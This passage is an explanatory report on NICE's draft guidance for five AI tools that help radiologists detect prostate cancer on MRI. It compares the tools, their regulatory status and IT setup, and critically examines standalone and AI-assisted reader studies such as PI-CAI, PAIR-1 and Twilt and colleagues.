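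Researchers have been particularly interested in using AI to settle borderline scores. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Can AI Improve Clarity for PI-RADS 3 Assessments on Prostate MRI?* (2026), Francesco Giganti discussed research in which AI raised or lowered initial scores of 3 and reduced unnecessary biopsies. Imaging Technology News' *MRI Study Shows AI Could Help Avoid Prostate Biopsies* (2026) carries DeepHealth's announcement of a study that combined radiologists' assessments with the company's AI in 787 men. The scans dated from 2014 to 2025, so the study estimated how many biopsies the men could have avoided rather than counting biopsies that doctors cancelled.

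To catch cancers that radiologists miss, the software has to analyse even the scans that look clear. A hospital could save effort by consulting the AI only when the radiologist scores a scan 3. In the PROMIS trial, that would have covered the 129 men who had a score of 3 but no significant cancer. It would have left out the 17 men whose cancers the radiologists missed, because they all had scores of 1 or 2.

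Triage would change the order in which radiologists read scans. NICE notes that UK radiologists typically read prostate scans in the order they arrive, because nobody can tell which are urgent before looking at them. If the radiologist reads each scan without seeing the AI result, triage changes when the scan is read but not how accurately. A scan showing cancer may wait longer than it would have in order of arrival if the software scores it too low. In practice, a "high priority" label also reveals what the software found, so it could affect the reading too.

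An NHS pilot uses Pi to speed up biopsy booking as well as to reorder scans. Digital Health's *NHS AI trial to diagnose prostate cancer up to a month faster* (2025) describes an NHS England-funded project at up to 15 hospitals, with a rapid service planned for Leeds in 2026. The Independent reported that a scan the software rates as high risk goes to a radiologist for priority review, and the patient gets a biopsy appointment the same day. If staff book the biopsy before the radiologist has read the scan, the software's rating will in effect determine who has a biopsy, unless the radiologist is willing to cancel the appointment.

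NICE's wording covers all three arrangements. Its listed uses include supporting the radiologist's decision and automatically prioritising scans. NICE's scope refers to a professional who reviews the images "using the software", which fits AI shown during the first reading at least as well as AI used as a second reader, although the phrase "second pair of eyes" sounds most like a second reader.

The assessment may have had to rely on indirect evidence for triage. The protocol on NICE's website excluded AI used without a healthcare professional, except that reviewers could include studies comparing AI alone with radiologists if there was little evidence on triage followed by a radiologist's reading. Such studies can show whether the software ranks scans sensibly, but not whether patients get a diagnosis sooner.

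### How the five tools differ

The table gives the details that NICE published in March 2026, based partly on information from the makers.

| Tool and maker | Scan types | Installation | Regulatory class | Unsuitable for, or may perform worse with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR (Siemens Healthineers) | bpMRI and mpMRI, but does not use the contrast images | Local or cloud | CE, IIb | May perform worse with image artefacts, metal implants, or incomplete or non-standard scans |
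| DeepHealth Prostate (DeepHealth) | bpMRI and mpMRI | Cloud | Quantib Prostate: CE, IIb. ProstateAI: awaiting approval in March | May perform worse with poor images, other prostate conditions, or earlier prostate removal or radiotherapy |
| ProstatID (Bot Image) | mpMRI, and bpMRI if the images are good enough | Local or cloud | UKCA, IIb | Unsuitable after prostate removal, with metal hip replacements, during or after prostate or cancer treatment, within 8–12 weeks of a biopsy, or after recent use of certain hormone drugs |
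| Prostate Intelligence (Lucida Medical) | bpMRI and mpMRI, including contrast images | Local or cloud | CE, IIb | Unsuitable within 6 weeks of a biopsy, after substantial prostate or urethral treatment or surgery, or with poor images, scans that do not follow the PI-RADS protocol or scans taken with a coil in the rectum |
| QP-Prostate (Quibim) | bpMRI and mpMRI, including contrast images | Cloud | UKCA, IIa (CE, IIb) | Unsuitable for children, after removal of all or much of the prostate, after treatment that changes how the prostate looks, or with metal implants that spoil the images, unreadable scans or scans taken with a coil in the rectum |

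CE is the European safety mark for products and UKCA is the British one. Medical devices are classed by risk, from class I (lowest) to class III (highest). Under EU rules, software that informs a diagnosis is normally class IIa, or IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health or lead to surgery. QP-Prostate has a different class under each system, so the class is a poor guide to which tool is safer. Either mark shows that a product has met the legal requirements for sale, which do not include proof that it makes NHS radiologists more accurate.

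The exclusions are not directly comparable either, because NICE lists formal contraindications for ProstatID, Pi and QP-Prostate, but only factors that affect performance for the Siemens and DeepHealth products. For example, a man with a metal hip is formally unsuitable for ProstatID, while Siemens's AI-Rad Companion may analyse his scan less well. A hospital that chose ProstatID would need to identify such patients before their scans reached the software, and read those scans without it.

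The draft guidance covers only people who have never had a prostate biopsy, so the tools' waiting periods after a biopsy are irrelevant. Other exclusions could affect more patients. ProstatID excludes people who have had "prostate treatments". If a hospital read that literally, it could rule out men who take medicine for benign enlargement of the prostate, which is common at the age when most prostate cancers appear. ProstatID is also unsuitable for anyone who has used antiandrogens, drugs that block male hormones, in the previous six months. That would exclude some trans women, whom NICE identifies as a group prostate cancer can affect.

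A tool can also perform worse in some patients its maker does not exclude. Hall (2026) reported in *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance* that one AI product had an AUC of 0.813 in 600 patients, but a significantly lower AUC in men on active surveillance. NICE left surveillance out of its assessment, so hospitals should not assume that a tool bought for new referrals will work as well for follow-up scans.

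DeepHealth Prostate is hard to trace because it has many names. It is also known as Prostate Suite and Quantib Prostate, NICE's scope calls it Prostate Health, and the company's October announcement referred to its Prostate MR Solution. These names may not all cover the same set of software. According to the protocol that NICE published, the York reviewers' searches for "Prostate Health" returned so many irrelevant studies that they had to combine the name with terms for MRI and AI.

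Approval of one part of a tool does not cover the rest. In March, Quantib Prostate had a CE mark, but ProstateAI, the component that detects suspicious areas, was still awaiting approval. NICE expected any tool not yet available to the NHS to become available during the assessment, and early-use products need regulatory approval for use in the UK. The October recommendation therefore suggests, but does not prove, that ProstateAI has been approved or soon will be. A hospital should ask to see the approval for ProstateAI before using it on patients. It should also check whether any Quantib Prostate study the company cites tested the same detection software.

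### Connecting the software to the hospital

The tools generally work with the makes and strengths of scanner that the NHS commonly uses, so most hospitals should not need a new scanner. Hospitals need a reliable way to send images out and get results back. Besides PACS, radiology departments use a radiology information system (RIS), which handles appointments and reports. The software has to connect to PACS to show a heat map beside the scan, and to whichever system holds the reading list to reorder it. At University Hospitals of Derby and Burton, Pi connects to both PACS and the RIS, according to the Royal College of Radiologists.

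Some tools also run on a separate website or through an AI marketplace, a platform that offers several companies' products. A separate website may be easier to set up, but a radiologist who has to log in to it for every scan could lose any time the software saves. Experts told NICE that risk scores and heat maps are most useful inside PACS. NICE also cites a review by Getting It Right First Time, an NHS improvement programme, which found that many radiology departments struggle to meet even the minimum IT requirements for a modern service. Hospitals with the weakest IT may therefore find the tools hardest to install, and some of them may also lack specialist radiologists.

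DeepHealth Prostate and QP-Prostate run only in the cloud, so patients' scans have to leave the hospital's computers. The hospital must establish where the company stores the images, who can see them, whether anyone could re-identify a patient and what the company may do with the data. Local installation keeps the images on site, but the hospital has to provide and maintain the computer.

### When the AI flags an area that looks benign

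Suppose the software marks a spot in the inner zone of the 64-year-old's prostate and gives it a score of 0.71, above the threshold of 0.5. The radiologist sees a round nodule with an almost complete capsule, which is typical of harmless enlargement, and would give it a 2.

The radiologist should first check that the flag marks something real and not a distortion in the images, then look again at the diffusion images. Under PI-RADS, a nodule in the inner zone that scores 2 on the T2-weighted images rises to 3 overall if it scores 4 or 5 on diffusion. If the radiologist underrated the diffusion images the first time, the flag has exposed a mistake, and the man should be offered a biopsy. If the diffusion images look unremarkable, the radiologist has to decide how much weight to give the flag.

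In PROMIS, 12% of men with a score of 2 had significant cancer. If a tool with 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity, like reader B in the earlier example, read the scans of 100 such men, it would flag about 11 of the 12 with cancer and 35 of the 88 without it. A flagged man's risk would therefore be about 23%, close to the 21% for men with a score of 3 in PROMIS. Raising the score after every flag would find those 11 cancers but also lead to 35 unnecessary biopsies.

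That calculation probably makes the software look more useful than it is, because it assumes that the tool is as accurate on these 100 scans as on any others. The software works from the same images as the radiologist, so it may miss the same tumours. If it flagged only 70% of the cancers and 50% of the men without cancer in this group, a flag would raise a man's estimated risk of cancer from 12% to just 16%.

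The radiologist can reasonably keep the score at 2, ideally noting why, or ask a colleague to look at the scan. The man could still choose a biopsy, so it seems fair to tell him about the disagreement. If the radiologist raises the score to 3, the report needs to give a clear target for the biopsy.

Radiologists have more reason to worry about rejecting a flag than accepting one. If a rejected flag turns out to be cancer, the hospital has a record that the software was right and the radiologist overruled it, whereas an accepted flag that leads to a benign biopsy looks like any other false alarm. NICE raises the question of legal liability when AI fails to detect a cancer, but a correct flag that a radiologist dismissed could be just as contentious. Radiologists who fear that outcome could accept weak flags, which would increase biopsies even though a human makes every final decision.

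## How well AI detects prostate cancer on its own

In a standalone accuracy study, researchers run the software on finished scans without a radiologist, then check its results against biopsies or other diagnoses. Such studies are relatively easy to do with stored scans, and they produce headlines about AI matching or beating doctors. NICE instead asked whether radiologists do better with the software than without it.

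That is why NICE's published protocol excluded comparisons of AI alone with radiologists unless evidence on triage was scarce. It is unclear whether the York reviewers included any of these comparisons.

The exception makes sense for triage because the software ranks the scans before a radiologist sees them. Standalone results are much weaker evidence that the software will help radiologists read scans more accurately.

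### The PI-CAI comparison

The best-known study of AI working alone is PI-CAI (Prostate Imaging: Cancer AI), which an international consortium published in *The Lancet Oncology* in July 2024. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025), a protocol for a follow-up study, summarises it. Sixty-two radiologists from 20 countries, with a median of seven years' experience with prostate MRI, each read about 100 scans from a set of 400. Of the 400 scans, 133 came from men with confirmed cancer of grade group 2 or above.

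The AI detected significant cancer better than the pool of radiologists, by more than chance would explain. It used only the bpMRI part of each scan, which has fewer images than the full mpMRI the radiologists had, along with the man's age, PSA level and prostate volume. The system combined five algorithms and needed about half an hour per scan, which would have been awkward in a busy hospital.

The AI may have performed better in this study than it would at unfamiliar hospitals. Its 9,107 training scans came from three Dutch centres, and the 400 new scans used to test it came from four centres in the Netherlands and Norway. Most of the test hospitals had probably also supplied training scans. Saha and colleagues accept that the study did not establish how the AI would perform with poorer images, in screening or in a more ethnically varied population.

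### A successor tested in new places

The follow-up study, published in *Radiology* in October 2026, tested a simpler model called PI-CAI-2B. It uses one algorithm, which researchers at the French company Guerbet first developed, and takes an estimated four to seven minutes per scan. The researchers trained the model on more than 18,000 scans from 14 countries, some collected through two EU-funded projects. They then tested it on stored scans from three clinical trials, in cities that had not supplied training data. PI-CAI-2B is a research model and not one of the five products that NICE backed.

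The AUCs in the table come from Hall's *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI and Unassisted Radiologist* (2026), and the last column comes from the protocol.

| Trial that supplied the scans | Men tested | AUC | Share with no biopsy or follow-up result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRIME: suspected cancer, 11 countries | 476 | 0.86 | About 33% |
| STHLM3-MRI: screening, Stockholm | 1,108 | 0.89 | About 67% |
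| IP1-PROSTAGRAM: screening, London area | 390 | 0.84 | About 59% |

The highest figure, 0.89, comes from a screening trial, and NICE's assessment excluded screening. The PRIME result of 0.86 is a better guide to AI's performance in the patients the draft guidance covers.

The last column shows a serious weakness in the reference standard. When a man had no biopsy, the diagnosis depended on at least two expert radiologists agreeing. If the AI flagged a cancer that those experts had overlooked, the researchers would have counted the AI as wrong. Because of this, their main test was whether the AI agreed with the final diagnosis as often as a typical radiologist would. They planned to estimate the missing results statistically when they compared the AI's accuracy with that of the original readings.

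In PRIME, the AI matched the final diagnosis for 83% of men, compared with 67.4% for radiologists. In IP1-PROSTAGRAM, the figures were 87.7% and 72.8%. Despite these gaps, the researchers concluded only that the AI was "comparable" to standard radiology readings.

That caution seems right. Under the protocol, the radiologists' figures are not the results of the people who originally read these scans. They are estimates based on the 62 readers in the earlier study, and seem to depend on how often those readers agreed with each other. Two imperfect readers agree less often than either of them is right. If each is right about 80% of scans and their mistakes are independent, they agree on only 68%:

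0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

An AI that was also right 80% of the time could then appear 12 points better than equally accurate radiologists. The protocol adjusts for agreement between readers and for how common cancer was, so the real distortion may be smaller.

The results also depended heavily on where the researchers used the model. At a strict threshold, its sensitivity in the two screening groups was 73–76% and its specificity was 88–90%. In Stockholm, the AI would have found over 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists did, but with more than twice as many unnecessary biopsies. In London, it would have found a similar number of significant cancers with over 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies. Part of the difference could lie with the radiologists, since an AI will seem to cause more biopsies when it is compared with readers who rarely call a scan suspicious. A hospital therefore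 can't copy a threshold from a published study and expect the same results. Saha and colleagues recommend that each site test the software on its own patients and keep monitoring it.

### Results for the five products

The standalone study most relevant to the NHS is PAIR-1, which involved several NHS hospitals and tested Lucida Medical's Prostate Intelligence (Pi). Pi detected prostate cancer about as accurately as expert radiologists, according to FMAI Hub's *AI Rivals Doctors at Spotting Prostate Cancer*. Hospital Times' *AI matches radiologists in detecting prostate cancer in NHS-backed study* includes comments from Lucida's chief executive and chief technology officer. The company has an interest in the result, but expert radiologists are a demanding comparison, and British scans are more relevant to the NHS than Dutch ones.

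Before relying on PAIR-1, a hospital should ask Lucida whether the test hospitals also supplied scans to train Pi, how many of the men with clear scans had a biopsy, and which threshold the researchers used.

The threshold matters for another claim about Pi, reported by Pharmaceutical Technology, in which the NHS said the tool can detect 95% of prostate cancers. That figure is a sensitivity, and it means little without the specificity, because software that flagged every scan would detect 100%. Among 1,000 men, 400 of whom have significant cancer, a tool with 95% sensitivity would find 380 of the cancers and miss 20. It would also flag 180 men without significant cancer if its specificity were 70%, or 354 if its specificity were 41%, the same as the radiologists' in the PROMIS trial. It also matters whether the 95% refers to significant cancers or to all cancers, since many grade group 1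 cancers are better left unfound.

DeepHealth's study of 787 men, covered by Imaging Technology News, combined the AI's output with radiologists' assessments, so it does not show how well the AI detects prostate cancer on its own.

In March 2026, a hospital in the United States was recruiting patients for a study of Siemens's AI-Rad Companion that compares a radiologist alone, a radiologist with the tool, and the tool alone. This design is unusually useful because it measures both the tool's accuracy on its own and how much it helps the radiologist. But the study involves only one hospital, so it can't show how much the results vary between hospitals.

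None of these findings applies to ProstatID or QP-Prostate. Hospitals considering either product should ask for results from the version they would install. NICE warns that evidence on an older version may not reflect how the current one performs.

### Moving a tool to different patients

The 600-patient study that Hall covered in December 2026 tested Siemens' syngo.via Prostate MR (version VB80). NICE backed a different Siemens product, AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR, which may not use the same detection software, so the study's results should not be credited to it.

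Emily Knott of Stanford University and colleagues presented the PROBE-AI study at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. They looked back at men who had a 3-tesla mpMRI scan before a biopsy. Overall, the software had an AUC of 0.813, and its sensitivity was 93.3% at a PI-RADS cut-off of 3.

| Group | Men | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never had a biopsy | 358 | 0.832 |
| Previous negative biopsy | 119 | 0.822 |
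| Active surveillance | 123 | 0.707 |

The first row corresponds to NICE's draft. The software did almost as well in men with a previous negative biopsy, but much worse in men under surveillance.

This drop in AUC probably occurred because the task was harder. Most men under surveillance already have a known low-grade cancer, so the software has to distinguish more dangerous cancers from less dangerous ones, whereas in new patients it mostly has to distinguish cancer from benign tissue. A change in how common cancer is would not by itself explain the drop, because the AUC does not depend on prevalence. Calculations that apply a tool's published sensitivity and specificity to a new group of patients can therefore be badly wrong, even if they allow for how many of those patients have cancer.

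The software also had lower specificity than unassisted radiologists across the whole study, and its specificity fell to 32% in the surveillance group. Testing only men who have had a biopsy makes specificity look low, but this should lower the radiologists' figure at least as much as the AI's, because radiologists' readings usually help to decide who has a biopsy. The software therefore probably does produce more false alarms than unassisted radiologists.

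### PARADIGM

Most of these studies used stored scans, so nobody had a biopsy because of what the AI found. PARADIGM, an international study led by University College London, is designed to address this limitation by enrolling patients at several centres and following them over time.

According to a copy of the study's registration on the website Syfrah, the radiologist and the AI each assess the scan without access to the other's result. The team then compares the two reports and merges them into one, which guides the biopsy. The researchers record whether the AI, the radiologist or both marked each suspicious area, then check the marks against the tissue. Every patient gets both readings, so there is no randomisation.

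Under this design, an area that only the AI flagged can count in the AI's favour if the biopsy finds cancer there. Cancers that both readers miss will still mostly go unnoticed. For example, if the AI and the radiologist each find 90 of 100 cancers and both miss the same five, there will be 95 known cancers unless someone discovers those five. Each reader will then appear to have a sensitivity of about 95% instead of 90%, though the comparison between them would still be fair.

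PARADIGM is designed to test whether the AI is "non-inferior" to radiologists, meaning no worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. The PI-CAI-2B protocol, for example, used a margin of five percentage points for agreement. Suppose a study used the same margin for sensitivity, and the AI scored two points lower than the radiologists. The AI would pass if the 95% confidence interval ran from four points lower to no difference. It would fail if the interval ran from eight points lower to four points higher, because the study could not rule out that the AI was more than five points worse.

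Passing is still possible with a true shortfall of just under five percentage points, which would mean almost 20 more missed cancers among 400 men with significant cancer. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the hospital gets in return, such as fewer biopsies or faster results. PARADIGM was still under way when NICE listed it in March 2026.

### Does matching radiologists mean helping them?

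Even if AI is as good as a radiologist, whether a radiologist with AI is better than either alone depends on which mistakes each makes and how the radiologist handles disagreements with the AI.

A hypothetical radiologist and AI tool each have 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity. Both read scans from 100 men with significant cancer and 100 men without it. Working alone, the radiologist would flag 90 of the men with significant cancer and 40 of the men without it.

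| Overlap between their mistakes | Cancers flagged by at least one | Men without cancer flagged by at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical mistakes | 90 | 40 |
| Independent mistakes | 99 | 64 |
| No mistakes in common | 100 | 80 |

An AI tool and a radiologist will almost certainly make some of the same mistakes, because both work from the same images. If all their mistakes were the same, the tool would add nothing, but that is unlikely.

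If their mistakes are independent, the tool flags 33 scans that the radiologist called clear, nine with cancer and 24 without. It also clears 33 that the radiologist flagged, with the same split. A radiologist who always accepted the tool's result would find nine more cancers but miss nine they had flagged, leaving sensitivity at 90% and specificity at 60%. One of them has misread each of these scans, so the tool improves accuracy only if the radiologist can tell when it is right.

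A tool that was clearly less accurate than radiologists could still help them if it reliably caught the few cancers they tend to miss and its false alarms were easy to dismiss. Standalone accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose between products that radiologists will use to help them read scans.

The inference is more plausible for less skilled readers. A radiologist who is less accurate than a tool could improve by deferring to it, even without being good at judging which of its flags are right. This fits the committee's view, reported by Healthcare Today, that the tools have particular potential in places without specialist expertise. A specialist who deferred to the same tool could become less accurate. However, PI-CAI drew its training and test scans from large specialist centres, and a tool that does well on those scans may be less accurate at a small hospital with older scanners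 and different patients.

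## Whether radiologists read more accurately with AI

NICE's committee thought the tools could make readings more accurate and consistent, but NICE's officials gave no accuracy figures in their press statements. The best check on the committee's view is therefore published research that compares radiologists' readings with and without AI.

The committee could have reached its view on fairly thin evidence. NICE's published protocol allowed the York reviewers to include case-control studies as well as randomised trials. In case-control studies, researchers choose some people known to have cancer and others known not to. These studies tend to make a test look more accurate than it is because they can leave out the patients who are hardest to classify. The reviewers did not plan a formal assessment of the risk of bias, which NICE does not require for early use, but they did plan to discuss any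 concerns about the main studies. If they found nothing directly relevant on the listed tools, they could use studies of other software.

### How researchers test AI-assisted reading

Researchers usually ask the same radiologists to read the same scans twice, once with the AI output and once without, because accuracy can vary more between radiologists than AI is likely to change it for any one of them. If one group used AI and another did not, a difference of two or three percentage points could easily be due to who was in each group.

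Readers may remember a scan from the first reading. Many researchers therefore leave a gap of several weeks, called a washout period, and shuffle the scans before the second reading. They also have each reader start with AI on half the scans and without it on the other half, so that practice during the study doesn't favour either method. This design resembles practice in hospitals where radiologists see the AI output during their first reading.

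Other researchers do not leave a washout period between readings. The radiologist scores a scan alone, then sees the AI output and immediately decides whether to change the score, as in a hospital that uses AI as a second reader. This design shows which scores the radiologist changed because of the AI. After a washout, some scores would change even without AI, because radiologists do not always agree with their own earlier readings.

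Researchers often include more cancers than a hospital would normally see because they need many to measure sensitivity precisely. Readers may then come to expect cancer and give high scores more readily. This is a serious problem in studies of screening, where few people have cancer. It matters less for prostate MRI because significant cancer is common among the men who have a scan (40% in PROMIS).

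The artificial setting may matter more. Readers in a study know that their scores won't affect whether any patient has a biopsy, and they often work on an unfamiliar system.

### The international reader study

The largest of these studies, *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025), followed from the PI-CAI project and tested its five-algorithm research system, which NICE did not assess. The study included 61 readers from 17 countries and bpMRI scans from 360 men with suspected cancer, 122 (34%) of whom had cancer of grade group 2 or above.

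Each reader read 60 of the scans with and without AI, four weeks apart. For the AI-assisted readings, they saw a map of suspicious areas laid over the scan and a score from 1 to 10 for the whole patient.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.882 | 0.916 | 0.03 (0.02 to 0.05) |
| Sensitivity | 94.3% | 96.8% | 2.5 points (1.1 to 3.9) |
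| Specificity | 46.7% | 50.1% | 3.4 points (0.8 to 6.0) |

In the earlier example of 1,000 men, 400 of them with significant cancer, gains of this size would mean finding about 10 more cancers and avoiding about 20 unnecessary biopsies. The confidence intervals range from 4 to 16 more cancers found and from 5 to 36 fewer unnecessary biopsies.

Sensitivity and specificity both rose, so the AI did more than make readers more or less cautious. Readers also flagged about the same number of men with grade group 1 cancer with and without AI, so the extra detection did not seem to bring extra overdiagnosis. The gains in accuracy are worthwhile but modest. They seem too small to support the claim Amy Rylance of Prostate Cancer UK made to Healthcare Today that AI could be a "game changer" for radiologists.

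Overall, readers gave borderline scores of 3 about as often with the AI as without it, but they gave more of them when the AI's own score was in the middle of its range. At an AI score of 6, for example, the share of 3s rose from 24% to 29%. Mid-range AI scores seem to make radiologists less certain. The AI made more difference to all-clears (scores of 1 or 2). Significant cancer was present in 6% of the scans that readers cleared without AI, but only 3% of those they cleared with it.

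The AI alone had an AUC of 0.947, higher than the readers achieved with its help. The readers improved only about half as much as they would have by simply adopting the AI's scores. Twilt and colleagues suggest that more training might have helped, since the readers had only six practice scans.

However, the AI had been developed using scans from three of the four centres in the study. It may be less accurate at other hospitals, where the readers' reluctance to follow it could be an advantage.

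In the original hospital reports, radiologists had given a score of 3 or more to 189 of the study's 360 men, or 53%. The study's sensitivity and specificity imply that its readers called about 67% of the same scans suspicious without AI and 66% with it. The hospital radiologists had the full mpMRI, which could explain part of the gap. But if the study's readers were more cautious because the setting was artificial, they would have produced more false alarms for the AI to remove. In that case, the gain in specificity might be smaller in a real hospital.

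### A commercial Siemens tool

In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues (2026) found no clear benefit from Siemens's syngo.via MR Prostate AI (version VB50), a product already on the market. NICE backed a different product, the AI-Rad Companion.

Six readers scored mpMRI scans from 100 men, 26 of whom had significant cancer. Two readers were experts, two had read 400 to 1,000 prostate scans, and two were residents (doctors training in radiology). Each reader scored each scan without AI, then immediately scored it again with the AI output. The researchers call this "concurrent" use, but the readers had already chosen a score before they saw the AI output, so the results are better evidence about AI as a second reader than about concurrent use.

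With AI, the AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.87, sensitivity fell from 89% to 87%, and specificity stayed at 73%. None of the differences was statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out gains like those in the international study, because the confidence interval for sensitivity with AI ran from 67% to 100%.

The individual changes are more worrying. The readers changed 35 of their 600 PI-RADS scores after seeing the AI output:

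- They lowered 15 suspicious scores, and in five of those cases the man had significant cancer.
- They raised eight scores of 2, and in only one of those cases did the man have significant cancer.

Of these 23 changes, 11 were in the right direction and 12 were in the wrong direction. With so few changes, chance could have played a large part, but a tool that was clearly helping should produce more good changes than bad ones.

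The results also did not support NICE's claim about consistency. Agreement among the six readers was almost the same without AI (κ = 0.58) and with it (κ = 0.57). For scores of 3, agreement was poor without AI (κ = 0.19) and slightly worse with it (κ = 0.13).

An earlier study of the same Siemens platform was more encouraging. According to Ponsiglione and colleagues, Winkel and colleagues found that agreement between readers on whether a scan scored 4 or more rose from 0.22 to 0.36 with AI. That study included a washout period and used an older version of PI-RADS. It also judged readings against the consensus of experienced radiologists, so it could not establish whether the readers who agreed more often were also right more often.

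About a third of the men in the 2026 study had already had a biopsy, so NICE's draft would not cover them. All the scans came from one model of 1.5-tesla scanner, so results could differ on the stronger 3-tesla machines. The American study of AI-Rad Companion should provide more direct evidence.

### Pi and the decision to biopsy

In the main 2026 study of Lucida Medical's Prostate Intelligence (Pi), *AI decision support for increasing prostate biopsy efficiency*, Sushentsev, Arya and colleagues combined Pi's results with scores that radiologists had already given without using the AI output. They did this to see which biopsies the men could have avoided. The paper lists Lucida among the authors' affiliations.

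The researchers built a risk calculator from the radiologist's PI-RADS score, the risk score from Pi (version 3.0), and PSA density based on Pi's measurement of the prostate. They trained it on 770 men and tested it on another 252 from six UK centres. The table compares the calculator with the doctors' actual decisions and with two simple rules that use only the PI-RADS score and PSA density.

| Who has a biopsy | Biopsies | Significant cancers found | Grade group 1 cancers found | Biopsies finding no cancer |
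| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men the doctors actually chose | 137 | 79 | 17 | 41 |
| Score of 3 or more, or PSA density of 0.15 or more | 144 | 78 | 14 | 52 |
| Score of 4 or more, or PSA density of 0.15 or more | 128 | 78 | 12 | 38 |
| Calculator, cautious threshold | 109 | 78 | 10 | 21 |
| Calculator, stricter threshold | 91 | 75 | 6 | 10 |

At the cautious threshold, the men would have had 28 fewer biopsies than they actually did, and doctors would have missed one significant cancer. The simple rule with a cut-off of 4 would have avoided nine of those biopsies without AI and missed the same cancer, so the advantage over that rule is 19 biopsies. A calculator using only the PI-RADS score and PSA density would be an even fairer comparison, because it would show how much Pi's risk score adds.

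The stricter threshold would have avoided another 18 biopsies but missed three more cancers. That is one missed cancer for every six extra biopsies avoided, compared with one for every 28 avoided at the cautious threshold. None of the four missed cancers measured more than 6 mm in any biopsy core or had tissue features associated with more aggressive disease. Missing them might do little harm, although men would still need follow-up in case a cancer grew.

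Of the 28 avoidable biopsies, 13 were in men whose scans scored only 2. NICE's existing guidance treats a biopsy as optional for such men, and their doctors presumably had another reason for concern, such as a high PSA density. The calculator could reassure these men and their doctors, but only if they trusted it enough to change their minds.

Several features of the study could make the calculator look better than it would be in practice:

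- Two radiologists reviewed every PI-RADS score before the researchers used it, a check that most NHS scans do not get.
- The researchers defined each threshold by the share of the 252 men in whom it would find significant cancer, so they seem to have chosen the thresholds using the same men they tested them on.
- The researchers assumed that men who had not had a biopsy did not have significant cancer. The 252 men came from the PAIR-1 study, and *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, which appears to be the main PAIR-1 report, acknowledges that 46% of patients had no biopsy and that the results probably miss some cancers.

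The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on a single missed cancer. If one of 28 avoided biopsies would have found significant cancer, the true proportion could plausibly be as high as 18%.

### DeepHealth, ProstatID and QP-Prostate

DeepHealth's study of 787 men was also an after-the-fact calculation. In its 8 October announcement, carried by Imaging Technology News, the company presents the AI as most useful when the MRI findings are uncertain. NICE had scheduled the committee's meetings for 15 July and, if necessary, 16 September, so the committee may not have considered the study unless DeepHealth submitted it early.

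A hospital can't judge the number of biopsies a tool avoids without knowing how many cancers it misses in the same men. In PROMIS, 163 men had a score of 3, and 34 of them had significant cancer. If a tool correctly cleared half of the other 129 men and wrongly cleared a tenth of those with cancer, it would spare about 64 men a biopsy and miss three cancers. If it wrongly cleared a third of those with cancer, it would spare the same 64 men but miss 11 cancers.

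These four studies do not show that radiologists read more accurately with any of the five tools NICE backed. The international study tested a research system, and the commercial reader study tested a Siemens product that is not one of the five. The Pi and DeepHealth studies did not test whether radiologists improved with the tools. None of the four studies tested ProstatID or QP-Prostate. The makers may have other results, so a hospital should ask them for a study in which radiologists read the same scans with and without the version of the tool on sale.

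### Less experienced readers and specialists

NICE expects the tools to help most where specialist expertise is lacking. The two reader studies give this view mixed support.

| Readers | Change in AUC with AI | Change in sensitivity | Change in specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twilt and colleagues: 27 non-experts | +0.053 | +3.7 points | +4.3 points |
| Twilt and colleagues: 34 experts | +0.018 | +1.5 points | +2.8 points |
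| Ponsiglione and colleagues: 2 residents | +0.02 | −4 points | +1 point |
| Ponsiglione and colleagues: 2 readers with 400–1,000 cases | +0.02 | −3 points | +2 points |
| Ponsiglione and colleagues: 2 experts | −0.01 | −2 points | −1 point |

In the international study, non-experts' AUC rose almost three times as much with AI as experts' did. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 0.028 to 0.078 for non-experts and 0.001 to 0.034 for experts. A rough calculation that treats the two groups as independent gives a difference of 0.035 (interval about 0.005 to 0.065), so non-experts probably did benefit more. By the same calculation, the two groups may have gained equally in sensitivity and specificity at a cut-off of 3, so it is less certain that AI would improve biopsy decisions more for non-experts than for experts.

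With AI, the non-experts had a higher AUC and higher sensitivity than the experts had without it, but their specificity was still lower. A hospital that replaced a specialist with a less experienced radiologist and an AI tool could therefore miss fewer cancers but send more men for unnecessary biopsies.

The review *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence* describes an earlier study, by Labus and colleagues (2023), in which AI also helped junior radiologists more than senior specialists, clearly raising the juniors' sensitivity and AUC. Some older studies reported very large benefits. According to Twilt and colleagues, Sun and colleagues (2023) found that specificity rose from 57.7% to 71.7% when 16 readers used AI on 480 cases. The smaller gains in the international study are probably a better guide, because it included many more readers and hospitals.

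Two smaller studies also found that less experienced readers benefited most, but neither proves that patients would be better off. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Biparametric MRI for Detecting Prostate Cancer*, three radiologists read scans from 105 men. For readers with low or medium experience, the AUC for significant cancer was 0.06 higher on bpMRI with AI than on mpMRI without it, but the confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.14. AI clearly improved the detection of cancer of any grade compared with bpMRI alone, but that benefit is doubtful because it includes grade group 1 cancers.

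In the second study, *Diagnostic performance of bpMRI versus mpMRI and AI-assisted bpMRI in prostate cancer*, AI raised less experienced readers' specificity by about 13 percentage points but had little effect on experts' specificity. Across all readers, however, sensitivity fell. Among the 1,000 men in the earlier example, a 13-point rise in specificity would prevent 78 unnecessary biopsies, and each point lost in sensitivity would mean four more missed cancers. Avoiding that many biopsies might justify losing one or two points of sensitivity, but probably not ten.

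NICE's view is also about places, while these studies compared individual readers. Twilt and colleagues counted readers as experts if they had read more than 1,000 prostate scans in total and more than 200 a year. That definition would class both a trainee and an experienced NHS consultant who reads 150 scans a year as non-experts, though AI may not help them equally.

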